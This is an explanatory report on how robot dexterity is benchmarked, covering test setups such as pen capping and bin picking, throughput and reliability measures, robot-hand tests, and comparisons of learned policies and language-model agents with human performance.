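# Measuring robot dexterity: benchmarks, comparison with software engineering, and trends toward human performance

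## What robot dexterity is and how a robot test works

Robot dexterity is a robot's skill at handling objects when the task needs precise, fast or coordinated contact. It is part of manipulation, which covers any way of moving or changing an object by touching it, including grasping, inserting, folding and pouring. Pushing a crate across a floor and threading a needle are both manipulation, but threading a needle takes far more dexterity. A robot can be dexterous with many-jointed fingers or a simple two-fingered gripper. Getting around a building is a separate skill, and robots are more advanced at it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that navigating robots were already in commercial service, while most handling and assembly tasks remained in the lab.

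Researchers measure dexterity with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed rules. Some benchmarks use physical robots, and others use simulation, where a physics program computes how the robot and the objects move. The same controller can do well in one and badly in the other, a difference known as the sim-to-real gap. Videos are a poor substitute for benchmarks because a viewer may be watching the one success in 100 attempts (Newman, 2026, *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*).

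### Putting a cap on a pen

Capping a pen is a small task that involves most of what makes manipulation hard. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the 18 physical tasks in its benchmark. A pen and a loose cap lie on a table in front of two robot arms, each with a gripper, and the instruction is to pick up both and put the cap on the pen.

The controller first has to locate both objects and tell the cap's open end from its closed end. It uses three cameras, one overhead and one on each wrist, and a reading of the robot's joint positions. The training images are 640 by 480 pixels. If the overhead image exactly spanned the 1.2-meter table, one pixel would cover about 2 millimeters, which is more than the clearance between most pens and their caps. The wrist cameras give a closer view, but the grippers hide part of the scene as they come together.

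The robot also has to plan the job. One gripper must hold the pen and the other the cap, without covering the ends that join. If the cap's opening faces the wrong way, an arm must turn the cap, or put it down and grip it again.

Then the tip has to enter the cap, which takes precision. Engineers call this a peg-in-hole problem, and it gets harder as the fit gets tighter. Many peg-in-hole benchmarks allow large tolerances because many robots have difficulty with tight ones, according to Industrial Assembly Taskboard's *Peg in Hole Tasks*, the documentation for a set of assembly tests. *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a robot arm controlled by OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only 2 of 20.

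Once the cap touches the pen, force matters too. Too light a push leaves the cap loose, and a hard push at a slight angle jams it or twists the pen in the grip. People feel this through their fingertips. Many robots have no force or touch sensors, but this has been less of a handicap than some roboticists expected. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges says he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone, by training on more demonstrations.

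Finally, the cap may slip, and the controller has to detect that and try again. In a similar simulated task, a robot passes a thick card from one gripper to the other and slides it into a slot. Chen and colleagues saw many controllers carry on with the insertion motion even after a botched handover.

### Scripts, learned policies and coding agents

A policy is the program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Vedder writes it as π(s) → a in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, where *s* is the state the policy takes in and *a* is the action it outputs. For the pen task, *s* would be the camera images, the joint positions and the instruction, and *a* would be the next positions for the arms and grippers. There are four main ways to control a robot.

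| Controller | Takes in | Puts out | Needs beforehand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripted motion | A start signal, sometimes a simple sensor reading | The same movements every time | An engineer's program and a fixed layout; no training data |
| Policy trained on demonstrations | Camera images and joint positions | The next short run of movements | Often a hundred or more demonstrations of the task |
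| Vision-language-action model (VLA) | Camera images, joint positions and an instruction in words | The next short run of movements | Broad pretraining, then usually demonstrations of the task |
| Coding agent | An instruction, camera images and a list of available functions | A program that controls the robot | A general language model; often some practice attempts |

The large majority of industrial robots follow scripts or a person's remote control. Rivière and Denain give the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. A script could also cap pens very fast all day if a feeder delivered every pen and cap to the same spot at the same angle. If a cap were two centimeters out of place, the gripper would miss it.

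A policy trained on demonstrations can cope with a cap that moves. The demonstrations are recorded while a person controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation. In Chen and colleagues' setup, the operator moves a "leader" arm by hand and a second arm of the same model copies it. A computer stores the images and joint positions 25 times a second, and a neural network learns to predict the operator's next movements from them. Four operators supplied 100 demonstrations of each physical task. On the arms that cap pens, a demonstration lasted 27 seconds on average, so the training data for one task comes to about 45 minutes. Reviewers checked each recording to see whether the operator finished the task and whether they hesitated too much. The resulting examples are clean, but they rarely show a dropped cap, which is probably one reason why so many policies continue after a mistake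 without correcting it.

A VLA also takes an instruction in words, so one network can do many tasks. Anthropic describes VLAs as pretrained policies that map camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. Many developers start with a network that has already learned from images and text, train it on robot recordings from many tasks, and then fine-tune it with a little more training on the specific task. Early evidence favors this approach. Rivière and Denain cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, over 1,800 physical and 47,000 simulated attempts, in which a fine-tuned pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task on nearly all tasks.

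The larger hope for VLAs is that they will transfer, meaning that they will perform well on objects, places or tasks that were not in their training data. Rivière and Denain found that developers seldom demonstrate transfer, and they advise against assuming it. A lack of data is a large part of the difficulty. Language models were trained on text from the web, and Vedder notes that robotics has no comparable source.

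Another way around the shortage of demonstrations is to use a coding agent, a general language model that acts by writing and running code. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment in which the agent's programs combine ready-made functions for perception and control. A program for the pen might call one function to find the cap, another to bring a gripper to it and a third to close the gripper, then take a new picture to check the result. Other software handles the details. In the GPT-6 Astra trials that Huxiu describes, the model supplied positions for the gripper, and a separate routine worked out the joint angles. Large language models are too slow to do everything themselves. When the same model directly controlled a four-legged robot's walk, at 50 commands a second, the run lasted about five seconds.

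The language model can stay involved throughout the job, or it can finish the program beforehand and take no part in the run. Programs finished beforehand completed most of the physical trials in EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials*. A model can also learn from practice instead of demonstrations. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a simulated test in which a model gets five practice attempts at each task, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes.

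A general model may still have learned something about robots in advance. Vedder writes that GPT-6 Astra's pretraining included first-person human data and teleoperation data. A system can also combine the categories, with a language model supervising a VLA and overruling its proposed movements. General language models held the top two places in the robot ranking reported in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) by Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations.

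### Grippers and hands

Most of the robots in these tests have grippers, typically two stiff fingers that open and close. Any other motion comes from the arm, which moves and turns the gripper. A gripper can hold a pen or its cap but cannot roll either one between its fingers as a person would, so capping a pen takes two arms.

A human hand has about two dozen degrees of freedom, which are the separate ways its joints can bend, and roughly 17,000 touch sensors. Some robot hands have 27 degrees of freedom, and some companies have packed thousands of sensors into a single fingertip. But according to Newman, no robot hand matches the human combination of flexibility, sensitivity, strength and reliability, and the tiny sensors do not stand up to heavy use. More joints also give the software more to control, and Newman thinks the control problem may be as hard as building the hand.

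A failed attempt therefore doesn't show whether the hardware or the software was at fault. Teleoperation helps to separate the two. When Chen and colleagues had expert operators control the same arms under the same task constraints as the policies, the operators capped the pen every time. The arms and grippers were therefore good enough, at least when guided by human eyes and judgment. None of the ten policies that the team tested in the same period ever capped the pen, so the shortfall on this task was mainly in the software. If the operators also fail at a task, such as one that needs fingertip touch, better software alone might not help.

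### One trial from start to finish

A trial, also called a rollout or an episode, is one attempt at a task from a set starting state. To set up the RoboDojo pen task, an evaluator uses a touchscreen that shows a transparent picture of the required layout over the live camera view, and moves the pen and cap until the two images line up. This step took an average of 14 seconds with five objects on the table. Curtains and fixed lamps keep the lighting constant.

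The evaluator then starts the policy, which receives the instruction and the first set of images. The policy returns a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the policy receives new images. This cycle repeats until the time limit, which Chen and colleagues set at 1.5 times the length that 90% of the demonstrations stayed within. The evaluator can stop the run if the robot is about to hit the table or cause other damage. If somebody instead frees a stuck gripper or hands back a dropped cap and the run continues, that counts as an intervention. A result that depended on an intervention is not comparable with one achieved without help.

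Three raters then score the video separately, without knowing which policy they are watching. They record whether the robot completed the whole task and give partial credit for the steps it got through. The success rate is the share of trials in which the robot completed the whole task. The partial credit gives a progress score, here out of 100.

A policy's success rate and progress score can be very different. In the July 2026 results, each of the ten policies had ten trials at capping the pen, and every success rate was 0%, while progress scores ranged from 0 to 10. On another task, filling a pen holder, Physical Intelligence's VLA π0.5 had a progress score of 28, again with no successes. Mistaking that 28 for a success rate would suggest that the robot finishes the job more than a quarter of the time. The progress score still helps developers distinguish a policy that fails at the last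 step from one that never grasps the first pen. For a user who wants the pens put away, only the success rate matters. These results predate GPT-6 Astra, and none of the ten policies was a coding agent.

After each trial is scored, somebody resets the scene by putting the pen and cap back. With π0.5 in control, ten pen trials took about six minutes including resets, and all 180 physical trials took 3.4 hours. Simulated trials don't need a person to reset them, so Chen and colleagues could run 50 per task instead of ten. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that tests of language and image models need no resets.

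That is true of SWE-bench, a well-known test of AI in software engineering. The AI system gets the code of a real project and a written report of a problem, and must change the code to fix the problem. A computer checks the answer by running the project's tests, and it can restore the original code for another attempt in moments.

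## Deciding what counts as matching a human

A 90% success rate is poor on a task that people almost never fail and impressive on one that people fail half the time. Comparing robots with people therefore requires a human result on the same task. Human parity means matching a specified human reference on specified measures and tasks. A claim of parity that omits any of these is hard to interpret, because a robot can match a person on one measure and be far behind on another.

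### Choosing the person

A robot can be compared with an unaided person, a trained worker at the same station, or an expert teleoperating the same robot. *Introducing PhAIL*, the launch post for a benchmark in which a robot arm moves items from one bin to another, reports that a person using bare hands moved 1,331 items an hour and a person teleoperating the robot moved 330. The best policy moved 64, which is 19% of the teleoperator's rate but 5% of the bare-handed rate.

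Most people who ask whether robots match humans are thinking of an unaided person. That comparison covers hands, senses and judgment together, so it can't show which of them the robot lacks.

A teleoperator uses the robot's own arms and grippers, so an operator's success shows that the hardware is adequate, as in RoboDojo's pen task. An operator's failure is harder to interpret. In *SLIM* (2025), a test of a four-legged robot with an arm, teleoperators were slower and less accurate than the learned policy. Cubes slipped from the gripper, the arm twisted until its camera was upside down, and the operators got tired. The policy's success showed that the hardware could do the job, so the operators struggled largely because the robot was hard to control.

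Remote control slows people down by very different amounts. In *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction*, Ali Pour, Martin and colleagues (2026) timed two people doing construction tasks by hand and through a humanoid robot. Carrying a tool about four meters to a bin averaged 4 seconds by hand and 72 seconds through the robot. Painting a sheet of paper took 47 seconds by hand and 149 through the robot, and 20% of the teleoperated painting attempts failed, mostly because of a poor grip on the roller. *Towards Human-level Intelligence via Human-like Whole-Body Manipulation* (2025) reports that an expert operating a different robot needed only 28% more time than a person working directly on a simple tabletop task, and 41% more on a task with drawers. A robot that matches a teleoperator could therefore be nearly as fast as an unaided person or many times slower.

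In *RL-100* (2025), policies that improved through practice on the physical robot succeeded in all 1,000 evaluation trials across eight tasks. When the task was pushing a T-shaped block, one policy completed 20 trials in the time an expert teleoperator completed 17 and a novice completed 13. But a person pushing the block with a finger would probably have been much faster than all three.

For a company deciding whether to use a robot, the most useful comparison is with a trained worker at the same station. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for an Amazon warehouse where robots place items on crowded fabric shelves with elastic bands across the front. In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, and people working on the same floor stowed 243.

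The robots came close to a worker's speed by using specialized equipment, but they lacked a worker's general dexterity. Their grippers have built-in conveyor belts and a plank that pushes other items aside, while a separate machine holds the bands open. People were still faster at rearranging items inside a bin, but the robotic station could do several steps at once. The station also relied on one person to check the incoming items, remove unsuitable ones such as liquids, and supply three robots.

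### Choosing the measures

The warehouse study measured errors as well as speed. Over 100,000 attempts, Hudson and colleagues' robots succeeded 85.9% of the time. In another 9.3% of attempts, the robot couldn't insert the item but kept hold of it, which lost only time. An item fell to the floor in 3.8% of attempts, and the robot damaged something in 0.24%. A person had to deal with drops and damage, and the team concluded that expanding the system would require a disproportionate effort to reduce them. To claim that the robots match the workers on quality, one would also need the workers' rates of drops and damage.

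A full comparison covers success rate, time, throughput, interventions, damage, cost and transfer. It also needs a definition of success that everyone applies in the same way. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that poured ice into a sink, then tipped the cup over while putting it down. Two of the three researchers watching counted this as a failure and the third as a success. The paper recommends writing detailed criteria in advance and having somebody else do the scoring.

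The time limit also affects success rates. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) points out that a faster policy can have a higher success rate simply because fewer of its attempts run out of time. If the limit is generous, a robot can match a person's success rate while taking ten times as long.

### Combining speed and reliability

Throughput is the number of correctly finished units per hour, counting time lost to failures. *Mulligan* (2026) uses this accounting in its robot tests: failed and timed-out attempts use up robot time but add no units. Suppose each attempt takes *t* seconds and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure costs another *r* seconds of recovery. An average attempt then takes t + (1 − p)r seconds and produces *p* units, so:

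**throughput per hour = 3600p / (t + (1 − p)r)**

The table works through a hypothetical job in which every failure costs 120 seconds.

| Who does the job | Seconds per attempt | Success rate | Units per hour | Hours per day | Units per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot | 30 | 95% | 95 | 20 | 1,900 |
| Person | 10 | 99.5% | 338 | 8 | about 2,700 |
| Robot that never fails | 30 | 100% | 120 | 20 | 2,400 |
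| Robot that works twice as fast | 15 | 95% | 163 | 20 | about 3,260 |

The person produces more than three times as much per hour as the original robot, but only about 40% more per day. Halving the robot's time per attempt puts its daily output ahead of the person's, but eliminating its failures does not, because even a perfect robot at the original speed finishes only 2,400 units. Rivière and Denain write that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, but that long working days can compensate. A household robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower and just as useful.

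Daily output doesn't include the time people spend helping the robot, though. The original robot fails 100 of its 2,000 daily attempts. If a person spends two minutes fixing each failure, that takes about 3.3 hours a day. The faster robot fails about 171 times a day and needs about 5.7 hours of help, so it outproduces the worker but takes up most of a worker's shift.

Recovery time can also be much longer than two minutes. If the original robot had to wait 20 minutes for a technician after each failure, its throughput would fall from 95 units an hour to 38. Reliability would then matter much more than speed.

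The formula assumes that failed attempts take as long as successful ones, with any extra time included in *r*. In the Amazon warehouse, placing an item directly into free space took about 11 seconds when it worked and 18 when the robot had to give up, so the extra seven seconds would count as recovery time. The formula also doesn't account for the value of anything the robot breaks. *SAIL* (2025) uses a related score that rewards faster successes and penalizes every failure equally, so dropping a towel would lower the score as much as breaking a glass.

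### How small errors add up

Long jobs require very high reliability at each step, because small differences in reliability compound. If a job has *n* steps, each step succeeds independently with probability *q*, and the robot can't recover from an error, the chance of completing the job is qⁿ. A robot with a 99% chance of success at each step would complete a 50-step job about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Under the same assumptions, a person with a 99.9% chance at each step would complete it about 95% of the time.

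Some steps of a task are much harder than others. Kress-Gazit and colleagues tested a policy that picked up two spatulas and flipped a pancake in all 23 trials, but lifted the pancake in only five and served it in four. The overall success rate was 17%, and almost all the failures came at the lifting step, so improving how it picked up the spatulas would not have helped.

Robots can also recover from some mistakes. *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* notes that small errors accumulate during a task but good policies compensate for them. If the robot in the 50-step example repaired half of its errors, its effective success rate per step would be 99.5%, and it would finish about 78% of its jobs instead of 61%.

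### Trained tasks, new objects, new places and new tasks

A robot may match a person on the exact task it practiced but fail when something changes, so it helps to distinguish four levels of parity. A robot might cope with a new room but not a new object, so the levels are not strictly ordered.

| Level of parity | What differs from training | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained task | Only small variations, such as an object's position | Opening the lock used in training |
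| New objects | The particular objects | Opening a different lock with a different key |
| New places | The room, lighting or layout | Opening a lock in an unfamiliar building |
| New tasks | The job itself | Replacing a lock, with no demonstrations of that job |

Physical Intelligence's robot has used keys to open a lockbox and a door, but this is evidence only for the trained-task level. Rivière and Denain found no demonstration with other locks. The robot also turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which they took as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. The company's models have shown more general ability at laundry folding and tidying, where they have worked with new objects and in unfamiliar homes.

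Even a small change in a robot's surroundings can make a policy fail. One of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' policies folded a shirt in 13 of 20 trials, but after the researchers reorganized their lab, it failed all eight trials from the same starting positions. Some policies do better. In *RL-100*, a robot was moved from the lab to a shopping mall, where it made juice for seven hours without a failure or any retraining. That is good evidence of transfer to a new place, but showing parity with humans would require a person's results at the same job.

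The broadest definition of parity comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization that rates AI abilities on five-level scales. At level 5 for manipulation, a robot handles diverse objects in any environment as well as a skilled person working under strict time limits. At level 4, it can do jobs such as unloading a dishwasher, but less efficiently than a person. To earn a rating, a system must consistently show most of the abilities at that level. The OECD placed robots at level 2 and found no benchmark that comprehensively covered level 4 or 5. These ratings describe the technology as of November 2024, so the scale is more useful now as a definition than as a measurement.

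### PhAIL's comparison with people

*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), short for Physical AI Leaderboard, measures parity at the trained-task level. A Franka Research 3 arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items from one bin to another, using one camera over its shoulder and one on its wrist. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, all of which appear in the training data. A typical run has eight items and a four-minute limit. Software chooses the policy at random. The human operator doesn't know which policy is running and intervenes only to stop unsafe movements.

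Arkhangelskiy tested four policies: Physical Intelligence's π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, Hugging Face's SmolVLA and the Action Chunking Transformer (ACT). The first three had broad pretraining, while ACT learned the task from scratch. All four trained on the same 449 demonstrations, about 13 hours of robot operation, with largely standard settings, so more careful tuning could change their ranking. The human reference comes from 396 runs in which people teleoperated the same robot with the same objects.

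Most robot tests count successes before a deadline, which discards a lot of information. *How do you know if you're making progress?*, a post by the PhAIL team, gives the example of a robot that slowly picks five items without a mistake and another that quickly picks five while fumbling two. Both can get the same score. PhAIL instead records *T*, the time taken to place each item, and plots the whole distribution:

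**F(t) = P(T ≤ t)**

This is the probability that the robot has placed an item within *t* seconds. The curve rises early if the policy is fast and eventually gets close to 1 if it is reliable. If an item falls outside the work area, *T* is infinite, so the curve can never reach 1. If time runs out while the robot is still working, the analysis records only that the item would have taken longer than the time observed.

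From this curve Arkhangelskiy calculates an average time per item, capped at 240 seconds, which equals the area between the curve and 1:

**capped average time = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt**

Human-relative throughput is the teleoperator's capped average divided by the policy's, calculated for each of the four objects and then averaged. A score of 100% would mean the policy matched the teleoperator. The table combines these results with the hourly rates and completion figures from the launch post.

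| Controller | Items per hour | Items completed | Capped average time | Human-relative throughput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person, bare hands | 1,331 | 100% | – | – |
| Person, teleoperating | 330 | 100% | 10.5 s | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 77.7 s | 13.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 77.2 s | 13.3% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 100.9 s | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 165.8 s | 6.4% |

The best policies took about seven times as long per item as the teleoperator. They fell furthest behind on the slowest items, so a uniformly slow arm doesn't fully explain the gap. Between 64% and 89% of runs, depending on the policy, ended because time ran out. The policies lost items outside the work area in 3.5% to 5.7% of attempts. According to the launch post, π0.5 ran for an average of four minutes between failures or requests for help. Human-relative throughput leaves out the time people spend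 on resets and assistance, so it can't be converted directly into output on a working line.

The best policy also depends on the measure. With a 30-second deadline, GR00T succeeded 51% of the time, π0.5 47% and ACT 44%. π0.5 was first on human-relative throughput. ACT was first on a third measure, the chance of placing an item faster than the teleoperator when one time is drawn at random from each. It won 13% of these comparisons, against about 10% for π0.5 and GR00T. ACT had more very quick successes but left more items unfinished.

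To check whether two policies really differed, Arkhangelskiy compared their whole curves with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical distance between two curves. The test reliably distinguished GR00T from ACT with 25 runs per object, and π0.5 from ACT with 30. Arkhangelskiy calculated that a conventional test would need 600 to 1,500 paired runs per object to detect a five-point difference in success rate. How many fewer runs the curve comparison needs depends on the policies and on the conventional test chosen. It did not distinguish π0.5 from GR00T, so the 0.5-point difference between their human-relative scores is no reason to prefer one.

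Moving the equipment had a larger effect. When the outer camera and the destination bin were on opposite sides of the workspace, the other bin partly blocked the camera's view. GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, and π0.5's fell from 51.1% to 45.0%. The policies also did best with wooden spoons, which had the most training data (340 minutes, compared with 134 for batteries). They averaged 71 spoons per hour and 35 batteries per hour. More data may explain the difference, but spoons may also be easier to pick up, and four objects are too few to separate the two explanations. PhAIL's developers plan to add objects that are absent from the training data, along with insertion and small-part assembly.

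## Testing robot hands

PhAIL's throughput scores reflect the combined performance of the arm, gripper, cameras and policy. To test the hand itself, researchers use small standard tasks that depend mostly on the fingers. These tasks don't isolate the hand completely, because a person or a policy still has to move the fingers, and the same hand can score well with one controller and badly with another.

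### Timed tests for people

Therapists use timed dexterity tests to follow a patient's recovery, and employers have used them to assess factory workers. The Box and Block Test measures gross dexterity, meaning movements of the whole hand and arm. A 15-centimeter partition divides a box into two compartments, one of which holds 150 wooden cubes, each 2.5 centimeters wide. The score is the number of cubes the test-taker can move to the other side in 60 seconds, one at a time. The fingertips must cross the partition before they release a cube. Healthy adults typically move between 60 and 90 cubes, with younger adults near the top of that range. *First Demonstration of Functional Task Performance Using a Sonomyographic Prosthesis* applies the same test to an artificial hand.

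The Purdue Pegboard tests finer movements. It began as a test for assembly-line workers, according to *Is Repetitive Workload a Risk Factor for Upper Extremity Musculoskeletal Disorders*. The board has two columns of 25 small holes. In the procedure described in *Do strategically demanding sports shape hand function alike?*, the test-taker places pins for 30 seconds with the preferred hand, 30 with the other and 30 with both together. In the final task, which lasts 60 seconds, the two hands take turns building stacks of a pin, a washer, a collar and another washer. The first three scores count pins or pairs of pins, and the last counts parts. A healthy adult typically places about 15 pins with the preferred hand and about 40 parts in the final task.

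Both tests are quick and cheap, and human scores are available for comparison. But they measure the eyes, arm and hand together, and neither records how the fingers handled the objects. The 2.5-centimeter cubes in the Box and Block test are also easy for a two-fingered gripper to pick up, so a robot with a fast arm could score high with very little finger skill.

### Specifications and grip counts

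Makers of robot hands often advertise the number of joints, their range of motion or the number of motors. In *A Benchmark of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands*, Liconti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that such figures describe a hand's potential, not how well it handles objects. Hands described in research papers aren't much easier to compare. For two hands published in *Nature Communications*, the team found only one measure reported for both, the space the fingers could reach.

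Another approach is to count how many types of grip a hand can form. The standard list, the GRASP taxonomy, has 33. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) concludes that this count no longer distinguishes one design from another, because even low-cost hands can now form all 33. One of these hands has an average peak fingertip force of only 2.14 newtons, roughly the weight of a 220-gram object, so many of its grips will be weak. Pei considers fingertip force, the thumb's reach across the hand and durability more informative.

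### POMDAR

Liconti and colleagues designed POMDAR to measure what a human-shaped robot hand can do with objects. The name stands for Performance-based Outcome Measures of Dexterity for Anthropomorphic Robotic Hands. The benchmark has 18 physical tasks, and a laboratory can 3D-print all the equipment and clamp it to a table.

The tasks come from classifications of human movement and grasping. Liconti and colleagues started with 14 patterns for moving an object within one hand, mostly from a 1984 list by Elliott and Connolly, and added the 33 grips of the GRASP taxonomy. Sixteen of the grips occur within the movement patterns, so one task can test both. They merged patterns that produce similar results. For example, three ways of turning a tiny object with the thumb and index finger became one task, removing a plastic screw from a threaded hole. Grips for scissors and chopsticks became manipulation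 tasks because the fingers have to keep moving. They grouped most of the remaining grips by the shape of the object. This left 12 manipulation tasks and six grasping tasks.

Merging makes the test fairer to hands with fewer fingers, which may reach the same result in a different way. But removing the screw doesn't show which of the three finger movements a hand can make.

Without mechanical guides, a robot could complete many of these tasks while barely using its fingers. It could turn an object by rotating its wrist, brace it against its palm or let gravity move it. POMDAR's guides limit these shortcuts. In the vertical tasks, the hand pulls an object up a rod past a series of notches, twisting it further at each one, from 15 degrees in either direction to 45. In the horizontal tasks, the object travels along a rail with increasingly sharp curves. Some rotation tasks have a clutch that keeps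 the object suspended while the fingers let go and grip it again. In most manipulation tasks, the arm either stays still or moves along a single line.

The guides also simplify scoring, because an evaluator can count the notches or curves that the object has passed. The six grasping tasks have no guides, since a rail might support an object that the hand was holding badly.

Each task has one score:

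**score = 0.8 × correctness + 0.2 × speed**

Correctness runs from 0 to 1. In the guided tasks, it is the share of the task completed. In the grasping tasks, a hand gets 0 if it never lifts the object, 0.5 if it lifts the object and then drops it, and 1 if it moves it successfully. Speed is the average human time divided by the robot's time, so a robot that matches the average human time scores 1, and a faster one could score more than 1.

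Liconti and colleagues describe this score as a measure of throughput, but speed affects it much less than it would affect a count of units per hour. A hand that takes five times as long as a person to complete a task scores 0.84, and one that takes 20 times as long scores 0.81, although the first would produce four times as much in an hour. The team gave correctness most of the weight because robot hands still have trouble completing tasks that involve moving an object within the hand. Once hands complete these tasks routinely, a score above 0.8 will be a poor guide to how close they are to human performance.

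The human times come from six people, who each did every task three times. They saw only the start and goal positions and chose their own strategies. Gloves recorded their movements, which were similar from person to person and matched the intended patterns. This is good evidence that the guides work, but six people are a small sample for a human reference.

A person also controlled the robot hand. One operator wore motion-capture gloves, and software converted the operator's finger positions into joint angles about 25 times a second. The robot was an open-source ORCA hand on a Franka arm. To compare levels of dexterity with the same hardware, the team locked some of the joints. The four versions had 5, 7, 11 and 16 degrees of freedom, all fewer than a human hand has. The first used only the thumb and index finger, and the second added another finger. The third used all five fingers, and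 the fourth could also spread them sideways.

Scores generally rose with the number of joints. Going from two fingers to three made the grip much more stable, but going from three to five, without sideways movement, added little. Every version of the hand could pick up the grasping objects, and results on the scissors and screw tasks were similar for all of them. Only certain versions could do some of the other tasks, including the one with chopsticks. Even the full hand fell short of human performance on the rotation tasks with the clutch, which it couldn't do reliably.

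These results show the effect of unlocking particular joints on one hand, not that a 16-joint hand is always better than an 11-joint one. Scores also depend on the controls. When the operator controlled the same hand with an Apple Vision Pro headset instead of gloves, scores fell on the two tasks the team compared, mainly because the headset's cameras lost sight of some fingers.

The operator also practiced each task five times, chose the robot's starting position, and worked out a strategy. A high POMDAR score under these conditions is not evidence of the robot's autonomy or judgment, because the operator supplied both.

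### Learned policies in simulation

Three benchmarks from 2026 test policies that control multi-fingered hands without a human operator. All three run in simulation, which only approximates real contact. *DexJoCo* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 everyday tasks, such as hammering a nail, folding glasses and unlocking an iPad. *HandsOn* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) provides demonstrations for 50 tasks and reserves another 16 to test transfer. *Evo-DexBench* (Cheng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) groups 30 tasks by the kind of movement they need, such as pressing buttons or turning knobs.

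| Benchmark | Tasks | Demonstrations | Simulated hand | Touch data | Best average success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DexJoCo | 11 | 1,100 | Allegro, 16 driven joints | Not used | 54.1% |
| HandsOn | 50, plus 16 for transfer | 18,000 | Wuji, 20 driven joints | Not used | 29.1% on the 50 tasks |
| Evo-DexBench | 30 | 1,248 | Shadow, 20 driven joints | 123 points per hand | 24.4% |

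The differences between these averages partly reflect how each team trained its policies. All three tests included Physical Intelligence's π0.5. It had DexJoCo's best result, 54.1%, when Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each task, and longer training on the two-handed tasks raised this to 59.0%. A single copy trained on all 11 tasks scored 35.0%. In HandsOn, a single copy of π0.5 trained on all 50 tasks scored 24.9%. The best HandsOn result came from OpenWAM, a policy that predicts what the cameras will see next as well as how the hand should move.

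None of these percentages compares the policies with people. The demonstrations show that a person can do the tasks through the simulated hands, but most were selected because they succeeded, so they don't provide a human success rate. HandsOn does allow a rough comparison of speed. About three quarters of its demonstrations finished within a third of the time limit. If policies had to finish that quickly, OpenWAM's success rate would fall from 29.1% to 8.3%, and π0.5 would lead with 14.6%.

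HandsOn shows most clearly which hand skills robots lack. Luo and colleagues sorted the 50 tasks by the skill that decides success and averaged the results of eight trained policies. They also tested GPT-6 Astra without giving it demonstrations.

| Skill | Example | Trained policies | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing or flicking | Spin a propeller | 51.3% | 35.0% |
| Moving a hinged or sliding part | Open a laptop | 42.9% | 6.7% |
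| Picking up and placing | Put a ball in a bowl | 34.9% | 6.9% |
| Working a button, trigger or knob | Use a camera shutter | 14.0% | 2.2% |
| Pouring or filling | Fill a cup | 13.4% | 0% |
| Turning or regripping an object | Unfold a fan | 11.4% | 8.0% |
| Using a tool on another object | Hammer a nail | 2.9% | 0% |
| Fitting parts precisely | Insert a peg | 2.2% | 0% |

The policies are best at the tasks that rely least on individual fingers, and a gripper could also do many of these. A shortage of demonstrations doesn't explain the whole pattern, because the precise-fitting tasks had slightly more demonstrations than the pick-and-place tasks, with medians of 413 and 392. But on the two tasks where Luo and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, increasing it from 10 to more than 430 raised π0.5's success rate from 7% to 83% at putting a ball in a bowl, and from 1% to 44% at using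 scissors.

Many failures came after the hand had reached the object. In one task, the hand has to move a computer mouse onto its pad and then click. In 443 of 800 attempts, the policy pressed a button too early, often as its fingers closed around the mouse. Another task requires two hands to turn two knobs to set positions and keep them there. Each hand reached its target in about half of the 800 attempts, but both knobs were in position at the same time in only 38. The policies completed the task five times. Usually, one hand turned its knob past the target while the other was still working.

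Wang and colleagues saw similar problems in DexJoCo. Policies picked up a camera or tablet but missed the button, and some put a hot dog in a microwave and then pulled it out as they withdrew the hand. When the cameras, lighting and table surface varied, π0.5's average fell from 54.1% to 40.3%, even though its training included such variation. In a test of language instructions, π0.5 entered a "2" on the iPad about 35% of the time, even when told to enter a different number. The iPad task's demonstrations may also be faulty. *Hi3R-VLA* (2026), which tests a new policy on DexJoCo, leaves the task out because 42 of its 100 demonstrations fail when replayed.

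GPT-6 Astra scored 5.2% on HandsOn's 50 tasks, below every trained policy, although general language models have led some other robot tests. It had to specify the position of each palm and up to 40 finger-joint angles through a single function, with no ready-made command for grasping. It reached the limit on model calls in 39% of its trials across the whole benchmark. Better tools might raise its score considerably, but Luo and colleagues haven't tested that.

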